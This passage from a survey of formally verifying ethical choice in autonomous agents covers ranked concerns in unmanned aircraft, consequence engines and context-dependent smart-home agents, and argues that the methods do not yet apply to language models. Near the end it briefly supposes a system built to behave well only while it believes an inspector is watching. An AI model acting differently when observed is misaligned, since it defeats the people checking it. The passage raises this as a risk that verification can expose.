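In *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) build such checks from small, reusable functions. One function splits a recorded history into steps, another pairs each step with each rule, and a third tests every pair. The pipeline always finishes, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of rules times the length of the history. A designer can add rules without rebuilding the pipeline. The pipeline does not explore what an agent's program might do next, so it complements AJPF but cannot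 replace it.

The verdict also depends on which facts the designer records. In Mendez and Brännström's example, a rule forbids an agent that knows the truth from sharing a lie, so any history in which it does so is invalid. They then record whether the agent is emotionally conflicted and narrow the rule to agents that are not, which makes the same act by a conflicted agent valid. A designer who refines the rules has to check that the new exceptions are intended.

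An agent can also consult the rules as it drives. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. A simulated car stops at a stop sign, then queries these rules to check whether it may enter the junction. People and cars could then use the same text, although terms that human drivers interpret easily still need precise definitions.

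### Why the method does not work on a language model

AJPF can evaluate B(car, busy) by looking for "busy" in the explicit list of beliefs that a Gwendolen agent keeps. A language model has billions of numerical weights and no such list. Researchers would have to establish which patterns of activity amount to believing that the junction is busy, and show that this holds in every context, before the formula had a definite meaning for the model. Fisher and colleagues made a similar point about neural networks in 2013, writing that the reasons for the networks' actions are "often quite opaque".

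The search would also be hopeless, because a language model can receive any text, while the junction agent receives only a handful of yes-or-no facts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. AJPF handles large ranges of input by reducing them to a few facts that the agent's plans depend on, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model's behaviour.

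Learning causes a further difficulty, even for BDI agents, because a proof covers only the plans that the program had when AJPF checked it. Fisher and colleagues left it to future work to verify agents that learn or make new plans, and suggested that such an agent might check each new plan before using it. Retraining a language model can change any part of its behaviour, so even a proof about its weights would apply to only one version.

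Proofs about systems that contain a language model therefore cover the software around the model, such as the guard that Sankar and colleagues verified in Lean. A designer could also put a Gwendolen agent between the model and the car's controls. The model might read the road signs and recommend "enter" or "wait", and AJPF would treat each recommendation as an incoming fact and try both. AJPF could prove that the car never enters while the agent believes the junction is busy, whatever the model recommends. This works only if the model's output is limited to a short list of messages and every command to the car goes through the agent. If the model also supplies the belief about whether the junction is busy, engineers have to test the model's accuracy separately, as they would with any other sensor.

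## Choosing the least unethical plan

An aircraft may have no lawful action left, or may follow the Rules of the Air and still be in danger. People expect a human pilot to break a rule then if it will save lives. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent for unmanned aircraft that can do the same. When none of its ordinary, lawful plans works, the agent requests new ones from a planner, each labelled with the harms and rule violations it risks, and carries out the least bad. The team used AJPF to check these choices and extended the work in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

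### Forbidding plans or ranking them

An earlier design forbids unethical actions outright. In 2012, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, which they had built as a prototype in simulation. The governor is a guard between the robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes to fire at a target, the governor takes three steps:

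1. It checks the shot against prohibitions from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking targets close to a cultural landmark. One violation is enough to stop the shot.
2. It checks whether the rules of engagement require the robot to fire. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
3. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be out of proportion to the military need, the robot holds fire.

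The governor does weigh harms in the last step, but only among shots that the prohibitions allow.

A ban on harmful actions works for an armed robot because it can always hold fire. An aircraft rolling down a runway without brakes has no such option, since even continuing straight ahead is a choice that may kill someone. A governor that vetoed every harmful route would leave the aircraft with no route to take.

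Dennis and colleagues therefore treat ethical concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when its alternatives are worse. They contrast this with Turilli's argument that a machine's ethical rules have to be absolute because punishment deters people but not machines. Their version of the governor is part of the agent and acts before the agent chooses a plan. All the ethical concerns apply at once, unlike contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only after a breach.

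### Concerns and ranks

The framework starts from a short list of general concerns. The agent should avoid, from worst to least bad, harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. Whether a manoeuvre violates one of these depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

The designer therefore writes specific concerns for each context. In the prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. A specific concern has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is the outcome to avoid, and i is a rank. A higher rank means a worse violation, and two concerns can share a rank. The ethical policy for a context is its ranked list of concerns. People outside the system choose the concerns and their ranks, although the agent chooses its own actions.

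*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) repeats the definitions from the 2016 version. Under these definitions, a concern means that the agent considers it unethical to "allow or cause" an outcome, so failing to prevent the outcome also counts. Every policy includes a dummy concern that no plan can violate, ranked below all the others, so that any real violation is strictly worse than none.

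### Comparing two plans

To compare two plans, the agent counts the concerns that each risks violating at each rank, starting with the worst. Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p risks violating. Then

p₁ is more ethical than p₂ ⇔ nₖ(p₁) < nₖ(p₂) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ.

If the numbers match at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

This formula restates the definition in the 2013 paper, which contains a misprint. The definition's first clause should apply when one plan's worst violation outranks everything in the other plan. As printed, it compares a plan's violations with themselves, so it never applies, because no concern can outrank itself. The misprint is harmless because the second clause, which compares numbers at a given rank, also covers the cases meant for the first.

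The second clause has its own fault when concerns share a rank. It requires "exactly one" matching concern in the other plan at each higher rank, though the intended meaning is presumably a one-to-one match. If one plan violates concerns of ranks 4 and 3, and another violates two concerns of rank 4, the clause read literally makes each plan more ethical than the other.

Dennis's slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023) give a slightly different rule. After setting aside the concerns that both plans violate, one chooses the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If those are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations in total is better. The two rules give the same answers in the three emergencies that the team studied, and they always agree if every concern has its own rank. They can disagree when concerns share a rank. For example, if plan A violates two concerns of rank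 3 and plan B violates a different one of rank 3 and two of rank 1, B is better under the 2013 rule and A is better under the slides' rule.

### Brake failure on the runway

The team based its emergency scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

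The policy ranks damage to the aircraft itself at 1, hitting airport hardware at 2, hitting people at 3 and hitting a manned aircraft at 4. The planner returns three routes:

| Route | Risks | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | own aircraft, runway lights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | own aircraft, person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight on | manned aircraft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

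Going straight on is the only route with a violation of rank 4, so it is the worst. Of the other two, turning right has a violation of rank 3 and turning left does not, so the agent turns left. An agent that minimised the number of violations would have gone straight on, because that route violates one concern and the others each violate two.

The code printed in the paper numbers these ranks in reverse, from 4 for damage to the aircraft itself down to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. An agent that combined this code with the paper's definition, under which higher ranks are worse, would drive straight into the manned aircraft. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the prototype must have used consistent numbers. The code for the next emergency follows the definition, so a reader who copied both fragments would get the wrong choice in one of the two emergencies.

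The policy also departs from the general list, which treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. Here, damage to the runway lights is worse than damage to the aircraft. Reversing this order would not change the choice of plan.

### How the agent runs out of lawful plans

Dennis and colleagues built the agent in Ethan, a version of the Gwendolen language. Ethan adds the ethical policy to the program and changes how the agent finds a plan:

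1. When a goal needs a plan, the agent collects the applicable plans as usual, but discards any that it has already tried for this goal.
2. If any plans remain, it picks the most ethical and records that it has tried it.
3. If none remain, it sends the planner the goal and the concerns that apply in the current context.
4. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating. The agent adds them to its library and chooses among them as before.

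The agent could instead send the planner its whole policy and ask for the best plan, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the ranking private. They didn't build a general planner, so a hard-coded substitute supplied the plans and their labels in each emergency.

The second emergency shows the whole cycle. An unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right and waits a set time for the turn to take effect. Its sensor still detects the other aircraft. The agent has now used its only ordinary plan for avoiding a collision, so it queries the planner.

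| Plan | Concerns it risks violating, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule (2) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), hitting an aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. The other aircraft matches the turn, so the agent discards that plan as well. The two remaining plans both risk hitting an aircraft, but the emergency landing also involves a rank 3 violation. The agent therefore returns to base and avoids the collision.

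In this design the agent assumes that its ordinary plans are ethical, and it compares harms only when those plans don't apply or have failed. If a right turn would take the aircraft towards a crowded balloon, the agent would still try it first. A failed attempt also uses time, which is short when two aircraft are flying at each other. The agent won't repeat a plan for the same goal, even if circumstances change and the plan would now work.

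Although the title refers to unforeseen circumstances, the programmer still has to anticipate faults so that the agent notices them, but doesn't have to know what the agent should do about them. In the brake-failure program, the ordinary plans apply only while the agent believes that "all is well", and a separate rule makes that false when the brakes fail. The rule covers no other fault in the printed version, which is abridged, so after a burst tyre that agent would still believe all was well and carry on with its take-off.

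### Landing with little fuel

In the third emergency, a low-fuel alert makes the aircraft look for somewhere to land, but it can't find a safe site. The policy ranks damaging the aircraft at 1, breaking the 500-foot rule at 2, hitting objects on the ground at 3, damaging critical infrastructure at 4 and hitting people at 5. The planner offers a field with overhead power lines (ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1), a field with people in it (5 and 2) and an empty public road (4 and 2).

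The field with people is the worst site because it has a rank 5 violation. The other two sites are tied at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the agent lands on the road.

### What the model checker established

AJPF's property language has no operators for ethics, so the team made the agent record extra beliefs as it runs, including which plans apply, which it has tried, and which concerns its current plan violates. From these the agent can derive the belief "others violate L", which means every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L.

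The team then checked four properties of the head-on emergency. Let φ₁ stand for the turn-right rule, φ₂ for the 500-foot rule, φ₃ for hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ for hitting an aircraft. The properties are

□(B concern(φ₁) → B others violate {φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄})

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others violate {φ₂, φ₃, φ₄})

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others violate {φ₃, φ₄})

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others violate {φ₄})

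The last one, for example, means that the agent won't choose a plan that risks hitting an aircraft unless every other untried plan risks that too.

In the simulated environment, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail. All four properties held. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

Together, the properties show that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one that is at least as serious. They don't cover the whole plan ordering, because they compare only the worst violations. For example, suppose turning left has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing. Returning to base, the only other untried plan, risks hitting an aircraft, and φ₄ is on all four lists, so all four properties would hold even though the ordering ranks the landing as worse.

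| Untried plans | Agent chooses | Four properties | Plan ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | turn left | hold | best choice |
| all three | return to base | last one fails | wrong choice |
| all three | emergency landing | last three fail | wrong choice |
| landing and return | return to base | hold | best choice |
| landing and return | emergency landing | hold | wrong choice |

Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they don't list them. One that would catch the faulty agent is

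□(D(aircraft, emergency landing) → B(aircraft, tried return to base)).

The properties do guard against some other mistakes. They identify the concerns by name, not by rank, so similar properties for the brake-failure case would expose an agent whose ranks were reversed. Going straight on would violate the concern about manned aircraft, while turning left, an untried plan, would not.

Dennis and colleagues call this work preliminary. They dislike adding beliefs to a program only to check it, because the added beliefs could affect how the program runs. They also leave open how well the method scales.

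### Checking more combinations of plans

The 2016 version tested the agent on many more plans. Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that the team replaced the planner with a component that labels plans at random, and AJPF then tried every combination of labels. With four concerns, a plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans can be labelled in 4,096 ways. This kind of result applies to whatever the planner might return, within the number of plans and concerns checked, whereas the 2013 result applied to three particular plans.

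Checking more combinations doesn't make the property stronger. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the check showed that the agent selected a plan only if all the others violated a more serious concern. That can't be quite right, because the agent still has to pick a plan when two have equally serious violations. Even if "more serious" were changed to "at least as serious", the property would compare only the worst violations and would miss the faulty emergency landing. Dennis's slides describe the result more strongly, as showing that the aircraft always selected the least unethical choice. Proving that would require a property that also compares the lesser violations.

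Another check kept the plans and their labels fixed but varied which plans were available. It showed that, in the low-fuel case with an empty field as a fourth site, the aircraft landed on the road only if the field wasn't available. This tests whether the policy produces the choices its designers want, as well as whether the agent follows the policy.

Dennis and Fisher describe this check as using the four general concerns instead of the five specific ones. The road and the field with power lines both violate only "do not damage property", so they tie. The 2013 labels include the risk of hitting objects on the ground, which separates the two options. Whether the agent prefers one option can therefore depend on how finely the designer divides the concerns.

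*Formal Raising* credits the work with showing that formal verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical available plan under a specified policy. The 2016 abstract adds the qualification that the agent does so "to the best of its beliefs". Readers can examine the properties by running the code, since the MCAPL Project's public repository, *mcapl/mcapl*, includes the ethical version of Gwendolen. Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* has a chapter on the program and its verification.

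### Remote risks and large harms

A label records that a plan risks violating a concern, but not how likely the violation is or how much harm it would do. As a result, a more careful planner can make a worse decision. Suppose the planner in the low-fuel case adds "do not hit people" to the road's labels because someone might step onto the road, and to the labels of the field with power lines because a farmer might be out of sight there.

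| Landing site | Original ranks | Remote risk added to road | Remote risk added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Empty road | 4, 2 | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Agent lands | on the road | under the power lines | among the people |

In the last column, all three sites have one violation of rank 5, so the agent compares them at rank 4. The field with people has no rank 4 violation, so the agent lands in it. AJPF would report no error, because the agent has applied its policy correctly to the labels it received.

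The planner could leave out risks below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a tiny change in an estimate could then reverse the decision, and someone would have to justify the threshold separately, because the proof doesn't cover the planner.

Under this ordering, several smaller harms also never outweigh a larger one. In the brake-failure policy, hitting a manned aircraft ranks as worse than hitting people on the ground, and the concern about hitting people counts once, however many people the plan endangers. If there were twenty mechanics on each side of the runway, the agent would steer into one of the groups to avoid even a slight risk of scraping the manned aircraft's wing.

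One reason to accept a strict ranking is that no number of broken runway lights seems worth a life. Experts can also probably agree on a ranking more easily than on how many lights equal one injury. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, add that numerical optimisation makes a system's choices harder to explain and verify. A strict ranking is therefore easiest to defend when the harms differ greatly in severity, such as broken lights and deaths, but is a poor guide when they are similar, such as deaths on the ground and deaths in an aircraft.

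According to Dennis and Slavkovik, Ethan's ethics are based on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of duties, such as avoiding injury and making up for past wrongs. Ethan adds a fixed rank for each duty in each context. These ranks make the agent's choices predictable enough to check, but leave no room for judgement in unusual cases.

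The counts also depend on how the designer divides up the concerns. If the designer split "airport hardware" into two concerns of rank 2, one for lights and one for signs, a plan that hit a light and a sign would be ranked worse than a plan that hit ten lights. Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that Ethan treats collisions with people and with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety. They wrote that researchers did not yet understand what makes a suitable basic concern, or how far labels should include severity and uncertainty. In 2023, Dennis still listed risk and uncertainty as a topic for future work.

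### Who supplies the labels

The agent relies on the planner's labels, and even the hard-coded ones have gaps. In the brake-failure case, runway lights stand on both sides, but the right turn has no label for hitting airport hardware. Going straight on has no label for damage to the aircraft, which a collision would surely cause. These omissions don't change which plan the agent chooses, but a missing label for hitting a person would.

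The agent can also choose only among the plans it receives. If the planner overlooks an empty field beside the road, the agent will land on the road and every property will still hold.

Arkin and colleagues' governor similarly depends on the robot identifying targets accurately and estimating its own uncertainty. They concede that robots could not yet do this in most situations. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that research on machine ethics often relies on such detailed information without saying so, and they call finding ways to obtain it a key open problem. For Ethan, engineers would need separate evidence that the planner finds the good options and labels them correctly, just as they would need evidence that the rescue robot's sensors are reliable.

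### Overlapping and unfamiliar contexts

Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft is in only one context at a time and that the designer knows every context in advance. They discuss what would happen without each assumption.

If two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare concerns from their separate policies. Suppose an aircraft has to avoid an intruder while landing. Both the landing and avoidance policies rank damage to the aircraft at 1. The landing policy ranks hitting objects on the ground at 2, and the avoidance policy ranks breaking the turn-right rule at 2. These ranks come from separate lists, so they don't show that the two concerns are equally bad. If one plan risks hitting an object and the other breaks the turn-right rule, the agent can't tell which is more ethical. Dennis and colleagues expect that the plan ordering can be extended to such cases, but the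 agent would need a further rule for choosing between plans it can't compare.

In an unfamiliar context, the agent has its general concerns but no specific ones. Dennis and colleagues propose representing each context with its own agent. An aircraft diverted to a strange airfield would send its general concerns, but not its ranking of them, to the airfield's agent. The airfield's agent would reply with the outcomes that violate those concerns at that airfield. For example, taxiing over a particular drain cover might count as damaging property.

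The airfield's agent would do part of an institution's job, since its replies work like counts-as rules. The two agents would need a shared understanding of the general concerns, which is hard to ensure when different companies build them. The aircraft's agent would also have to trust the replies. If the airfield's operators wanted to keep damaged aircraft away, their agent could report that every possible landing would endanger people, and the aircraft's agent could not check this before choosing.

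## Which ethical properties can be specified and proved

Ideally, we would prove that an agent that reasons about right and wrong always does the right thing, but nobody can turn that into a formula because people disagree about what the right thing is. Dennis and Fisher give the example of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about whether to divert it, and a slight change in the story can change their answers. Researchers therefore have to prove narrower properties. The checks on Ethan, which compared the chosen plan with its alternatives under a fixed ranking, were one attempt, and there have been several since.

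### Predicting what each action will do

Ethan needed a planner to supply the harms that each plan risked. A consequence engine works out the harms itself by simulating every available action before the robot acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilt an existing consequence engine so that AJPF could check it.

In the test scenario, a robot crosses a floor with a hole in it while two people walk towards the hole. People swerve to avoid collisions, so the robot can save someone by getting in their way. It chooses an action as follows:

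1. The engine simulates each action and records what would happen to the people and to the robot.
2. It scores each outcome by severity, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
3. It keeps the actions with the lowest total for the people and, among those, the ones with the lowest total for the robot.
4. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

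Winfield and colleagues had tested an earlier version on small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. When one person was in danger, the robot diverted that person every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

For the formal check, Dennis and colleagues replaced the floor with a grid of 25 squares and put the hole in the middle. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person. They therefore checked a weaker property: if the robot believes that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person never falls. They report that this held for both people.

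PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, found that the first person never falls but the second falls 71.9% of the time. This happens because the robot always starts by moving to the safe square nearest its goal, before it can tell that anyone is in danger. That square is in a far corner, and from there the hole blocks the robot's way to the second person. The property can still be true because it requires nothing of the robot when there is no safe path. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a move will make a later rescue impossible. The formula as printed is even weaker, because it applies only to runs in which the person is in danger and within reach at every moment, and the robot never believes anyone is in danger at the start.

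Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They used AJPF to prove that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This result holds in any surroundings, but it protects people only if the predictions are right.

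### A robot that steps in

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tested a similar design on real robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). Two humanoid NAO robots, one standing in for a person, shared an arena with one object marked as dangerous and one marked as safe. If every task the other robot's controller proposed would leave the person too close to danger, a planner added three points where the robot could intercept the person.

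A decision module written as a BDI agent then compared the options under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people first, then obey orders, then protect itself. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but acknowledged their obvious shortcomings. The team reports one representative trial for each situation.

| Situation | What the robot did |
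|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object | went to the safe object instead |
| The person ordered it to the dangerous object | obeyed |
| The person walked towards danger | intercepted them, then went to the safe object |
| The person walked towards danger after ordering the robot there too | intercepted them, then obeyed |

To verify the decision module, the team automatically translated its Python code into a model that AJPF could run. AJPF then tried every possible result of comparing the tasks. The properties require that no other task is safer for the person than the chosen one. If another task is better for obedience or for the robot's own safety, the chosen task must be better under a higher law.

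The printed formulas don't all match this description. The paper defines its comparison symbol in two opposite ways, and under either definition a correct robot would fail at least one formula. The team presumably checked formulas that match the text.

With two tasks, each proof covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. The simulated environment included impossible cases, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Excluding these cases left about 1.7 million states, and each proof took around three days. The team could then also prove that the module always picks a task, which had been false when comparisons could be circular.

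Bremner and colleagues consider checking three tasks enough because the planner adds three. But in the rescue trials the robot compared five options: the two objects and the three interception points. The module compares tasks in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, though AJPF did not check that case.

### When circumstances change

What people want from an agent can depend on the situation. People need light in the evening, for example, but not when they are asleep. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a type of agent called JUNO. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night and people are awake", and a set of changes that apply while the condition holds. These can affect how good or bad an outcome is, the agent's goals, and whom an outcome helps or harms. On every cycle the agent returns to its default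 values and applies the changes for the current contexts, while its moral theory stays the same.

The test case was a smart home that could turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the residents. The team built two versions of the agent:

- The utilitarian version chooses the action whose consequences have the highest total value.
- The Kantian version rejects any action that uses someone merely as a means. If an action affects someone on the way to a goal, that person must also benefit from the goal.

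When the children are noisy, the utilitarian agent turns on the console to keep them quiet, whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian agent turns it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent watching television.

Dennis and colleagues didn't try to prove which agent was right about the console. They checked a requirement that both should meet:

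□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

AJPF proved this for both agents, whatever the order of the contexts, although the formula sets no deadline for the evacuation. The Kantian theory alone could not have guaranteed this property, because it only rules out actions. Under that theory, evacuating the house on a quiet evening is as permissible as turning on the lights. The agent therefore uses the utilitarian values to choose among the permitted actions.

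This kind of check is useful if residents can edit the values themselves. If a new setting for screen time accidentally stopped the house from evacuating, AJPF would produce a counterexample.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher use an example from JUNO to argue that such checks are needed even if the people affected have approved the agent's values. Another version of the smart home followed the principle of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects. Among other things, it forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

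The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. If a fire breaks out in the dark, the house has to bring about this chain of events:

lights on → people can see → people leave → people are safe

Having the lights on is slightly bad but is also the means to safety, so the principle forbids it and the house does not evacuate its residents. Residents who read the list of values would probably have approved it, since it makes safety far more important than electricity. The researchers hadn't foreseen the problem either, and they could not agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect.

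That change would not be enough in the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, because the principle also requires an action to have at least one intended effect with a positive value. The model's only intended effects are that the lights are on and that people leave, and neither has a positive value, so the designers would also have to list safety as an intended effect. A model checker would expose this omission, but someone approving the values could easily miss it.

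Dennis and Fisher conclude that designers need two kinds of property:

- **Correct implementation:** the program applies its theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical action under that theory.
- **Correct rules:** the theory and values produce the right choice in particular scenarios, such as evacuating whenever there is a fire.

Checking that a system applies its rules correctly and checking the rules themselves roughly correspond to what engineers call verification and validation. The house that would not evacuate applied the principle of double effect exactly, so its implementation was correct, and only checking a property of the rules could reveal the mistake.

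Scenario checks need an answer that people agree on. Almost everyone wants a burning house evacuated, but people don't agree on the trolley problem, so there a designer can check only that the agent applies its ethical theory correctly. For agents that learn their users' values, Dennis and Fisher suggest rerunning standard scenarios while the agent is in use and flagging any values that conflict with common ethical standards.

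### Uncertain outcomes and competing theories

An agent may be unsure both what its actions will lead to and which moral theory to follow. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for such cases, based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision by how it would look afterwards. An outcome is regrettable under a theory if another plan could have turned out better and also had better prospects when the agent chose. If the plan with the best prospects turns out badly, that is bad luck and doesn't count as regrettable.

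For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of regrettable outcomes under every theory. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest one. Theories can be ranked or equal. A lower-ranked theory cannot count against a plan in a comparison where that plan is better under a higher-ranked theory.

Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. Each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission. Both would then live with probability 0.6, only Hal would die with probability 0.15, only Carla would die with probability 0.15, and both would die with probability 0.1. One theory gives each death a value of −10, and the other forbids stealing. Applying the method to Hal's three plans gives these results:

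| Plan | Expected value | Regret over deaths | Regret over stealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two hours | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal at once | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

Stealing at once has the best expected value, so under the theory about deaths Hal has nothing to regret if he does it, even if someone dies. Under the theory that bans stealing, he has something to regret whatever the outcome of stealing. He should steal at once if the theory about deaths ranks higher, and wait if the ban does.

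If the theories rank equally, waiting has the lowest total, even though it leaves Hal with an 84% chance of dying. Ranking two theories equally is therefore not neutral, because the total measures how likely regret is but not how serious it is, so a theft after which both people live counts as much as a death.

Kolker and colleagues got a different answer in a longer version of the story. It has ten-minute steps and separate theories for Hal's and Carla's welfare. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and a 20% chance of being caught on his way to Carla's house. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the total from 0.109 to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal. The increase of 0.128 equals 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4, the chance that Hal survives two steps and isn't caught. The ban probably made little difference because Hal rarely lives long enough to steal, but his low chance of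 survival is a poor reason to take the ban less seriously.

The planner solved these cases in under a tenth of a second, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Contradictions, hard rules and ties

Some faults in a set of ethical rules can be detected without agreement on the right answer. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write rules about ethical risk in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the risk of harm is high" can be partly true. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a graph that links each rule to the statements it uses and produces, and search it for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules.

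Suppose a care robot has three rules: severe pain means high risk, the robot must call a nurse when risk is high, and it must not call a nurse when pain is severe. The search would find the contradiction but wouldn't determine whether the robot should call. A set of rules that required the robot to neglect patients could also pass the search, as long as the rules didn't contradict each other.

*Formal Raising*, from October 2026, compares actions much as Ethan compares plans, but with priorities instead of ranks. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate "protection of life" (priority 100) and lying would violate "truthfulness" (priority 50), so the program lies, even though it has no special exception for lying to attackers.

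The framework also has hard rules, which no priority can override, and it reports a tie instead of settling it arbitrarily. A person could then decide, or the designers could add another property. Reporting a tie is reasonable in some dilemmas. But like Ethan, the program counts a violation once, however many people die, so it would also report a tie in the trolley problem if the two options differed only in the number of deaths.

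Developers could use such properties throughout a language model's development, for example by turning checked decisions into training examples. So far, the demonstration program covers only the comparison of actions. For the language model itself, *Formal Raising* suggests specifying tool calls and other interfaces, much as guards do, rather than the model's inner workings.

### Proving that an agent follows a bad policy

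The strongest objection to this work is that proving an agent follows a policy does not show that the policy is right. Bremner and colleagues verified their robot against laws they consider inadequate. The example policy in *Formal Raising* has a more serious problem, because it makes non-discrimination a hard rule and protection of life an ordinary one. If the only way to save someone involved a discriminatory criterion, the program would let that person die, and a proof that it follows its policy would still succeed.

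*Formal Raising* accepts that a proof is relative to the chosen policy, but argues that writing the policy down exposes disagreements. Two institutions could run the same program with different priorities and see where its decisions differ. This argument is partly convincing, since anyone can find the problem with the hard rule by reading a table of eight properties, which would be impossible if the rule were encoded in a neural network's weights. But the example of the house that would not evacuate shows that people can read a policy and still miss what it implies, so they also need to check it against scenarios.

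Someone also has to decide whose objections count. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest that regulators could set general requirements, designers could add stricter ones, and users could add their own preferences. They mention a plan by Germany's transport ministry under which driverless cars would damage property rather than injure people, and would not classify people by characteristics such as age. A ranking like Ethan's can express the rule about property. The rule about classifying people raises the same difficulty as Priya and Rao's fairness test, because it depends on what the car would have done if the people's ages had been different.

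The same tools can implement a harmful policy. Swapping two entries in the consequence engine's order of priority would make it protect the robot before people, and AJPF could prove that it did so. Dennis and colleagues warn that their method for changing contexts could equally produce unethical behaviour in chosen contexts. For example, a manufacturer could make a car drive considerately only while it believes an inspector is present. AJPF would reveal this where test drives with an inspector would not, because it tries every context, but only if someone outside the company had the code and checked the right property.

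Dennis and colleagues argue that clear, open policies make deliberately unethical systems harder to deploy, though they don't claim that openness prevents misuse. *Formal Raising* proposes a hard rule that only authorised people may change the priorities. This would protect a good policy from outsiders, but would also make a bad policy harder to correct.

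## The rights of agents within an institution

Every rule that makes an agent more predictable to others takes away some of its choices. Under the safety rules for the two waiting cars, for example, the eastbound car must let the westbound car go first. If the westbound car breaks down before it enters the crossing, the eastbound car must keep waiting even though the crossing is empty.

*Rights for Multi-agent Systems* (Alonso, 2002) argues that social laws are too restrictive when designers cannot fully specify in advance what agents will do. Alonso proposes rights as a "halfway concept" between letting agents do as they like and fixing their behaviour at design time. Lawyers had already found that the word "right" covers several things, and a designer has to choose between them.

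### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four legal positions that people call rights, each of which has a matching position for someone else. Huhns and Singh explain these positions for software agents in *Agent Jurisprudence*. All four occur at the junction.

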